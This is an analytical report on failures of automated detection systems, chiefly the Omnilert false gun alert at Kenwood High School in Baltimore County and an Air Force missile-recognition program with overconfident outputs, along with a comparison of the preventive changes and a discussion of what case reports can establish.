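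The district relied on human review to stop false alarms. Its central safety staff check each alert, then either validate it and call the police or cancel it. Principals and others receive the alerts only for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the following timeline for 20 October 2025. The dispatch time comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

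| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert about Taki Allen, 16, who is outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
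| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Officers with guns drawn then detained Allen and three friends and found no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* dates the cancellation to after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline.

The state's Inspector General for Education investigated how a cancelled alert led to an armed response. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after contacting the police. The district claimed that it had trained its principals in person, but investigators found no attendance records to confirm this.

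The lawyer for the students, who sued in November 2026, says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). No court has ruled on this claim. The district needs better notifications if she missed a message, but a firm rule about who may call the police if she overrode a decision.

Whichever version is right, the reviewers corrected the detector's mistake within two minutes, and someone outside the review process undid the correction. The warning also became more definite as people passed it on. Omnilert's alert was for a possible gun, but the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the image of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

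Omnilert first said that the system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. After the students sued, the company apologised to them and said that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This is a reasonable defence of a low threshold. The same product gave no alert before a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. A higher threshold might have spared Allen, but it could also make such misses more common.

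The defence is weaker for the rest of the system, because the choice of who receives alerts is part of its design. Fifteen people received this one, ten of them in the police department. Presumably three of the 15 were the reviewers, which leaves 12 with no part in the decision. The district has had thousands of alerts, and if 3,000 had each gone to 12 such people, there would have been 36,000 chances for somebody to act on an alert they were only supposed to read. The inspector general sensibly advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and hold training twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the school system loses control of the notifications once police are involved.

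Several details about the detector remain in dispute. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's staff approved the image before forwarding it. If so, one human check had already failed, perhaps because the image misled people as well as the software.

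Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as 99% false positives. That goes too far, because an alert about a gun brought in for show and tell could be correct without requiring police. The students' lawyer claims there are 12 false alarms a day across the county. With 9,500 cameras, that is about one per camera every two years, but a single office has to review the alarms from every camera.

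The inspector general found no racial bias in the case of Allen, who is Black, reasoning that the software examines objects and ignores race. But a detector that isn't given a person's race can still raise more false alarms for one racial group, for example if it has trouble separating an object from a dark-skinned hand. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test for bias.

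### An Air Force target recogniser

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 description of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

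These figures come from an official's remarks, not a published test. Simpson did not say how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a correct answer. The program was probably doing something harder than answering a yes-or-no question, such as locating or counting missiles, because yes-or-no answers that are right 25% of the time would be right 75% of the time if reversed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change made the program perform worse.

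An analyst who trusted the program's stated confidence would have expected it to be wrong one time in ten, but it was wrong three times in four. Simpson blamed the training data. The military may have plenty of overhead images but few pictures of an enemy's missiles from other angles, and those are difficult to collect. Comparing the new images with the training data, as military test guidance recommends, might have revealed the change of angle. The Air Force discovered the failure in a test, before anyone had to act on the program's answers.

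### Which changes would have prevented the harm

An accident can have several causes, each of them necessary, so asking whether a particular change would have prevented the harm is more useful than looking for a single cause to blame. The table gives rough judgments based on the evidence above. For the Air Force program, the harm is the wrong answers themselves.

| Case | Detector suited to the field | Operator better able to check | Better communication |
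| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Patriot | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Baltimore County | Yes | No, reviewers had already cancelled the alert | Yes |
| Air Force | Probably | Unknown | Not applicable |

Unmodelled variability explains the Air Force failure best. It also contributed to the failures in Tempe, where a person behaved unexpectedly, and in Iraq, where the mix of objects in the sky was unexpected. The Baltimore County failure had a different cause. A teenager eating crisps outside a school is not unusual, and both Omnilert and the district expected false alarms, which is why they had reviewers. They were mistaken about what people would do with an alert after the reviewers had dealt with it.

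The operator's role mattered most in Tempe, because Uber gave one person a long, dull task and left almost no time to recover from a lapse. In Iraq, crews were trained to trust the software, and that training combined with poor information to cause harm.

These distinctions affect what an organisation should buy or change. More varied training images could fix the Air Force program, but they would not make a school principal less likely to miss a cancellation. A second person in Uber's car might have saved Herzberg, but another reviewer in Baltimore County would have cancelled the alert again.

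### What a case report can establish

A good case report can show the steps that led to a failure. It can also prove that the failure is possible, which is enough to refute an absolute claim such as "police will come only if a reviewer validates the alert". The NTSB's report is particularly strong evidence because the car recorded its own classifications and a camera recorded the driver's gaze. The accounts of Baltimore County depend more on interviews and the claims of parties to a lawsuit.

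Case reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators choose a case when something has gone wrong and seldom examine the uneventful days on which the same faults were present. Even a reliable count of alerts helps little with only one known failure. If Baltimore County has had 3,000 alerts and Allen's was the only cancelled alert that led to an armed response, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 120,000 alerts to one in 540. Hoodline (2025) reported a second police response to an Omnilert false alarm, at Parkville High School a few weeks later, which suggests that the problem was not unique. This second case doesn't narrow the range much, and it may not have involved a cancelled alert.

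Hindsight can also make warnings seem more obvious than they were. Investigators of the crash in Tempe knew which 500 feet of road to inspect, so the brick path and the signs stood out. A developer with hundreds of miles to survey would find many odd features, most of them harmless. To learn whether such features predict accidents, researchers would have to compare accident sites with similar places where no accidents occurred.

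Organisations often already have the data for a better estimate. Uber could have reviewed recordings from a random sample of trips and counted how often drivers looked away for more than a few seconds. Baltimore County could use its alert records to count how many cancelled alerts still led someone to contact the police, including cases where an officer asked a question and nobody drew a gun.
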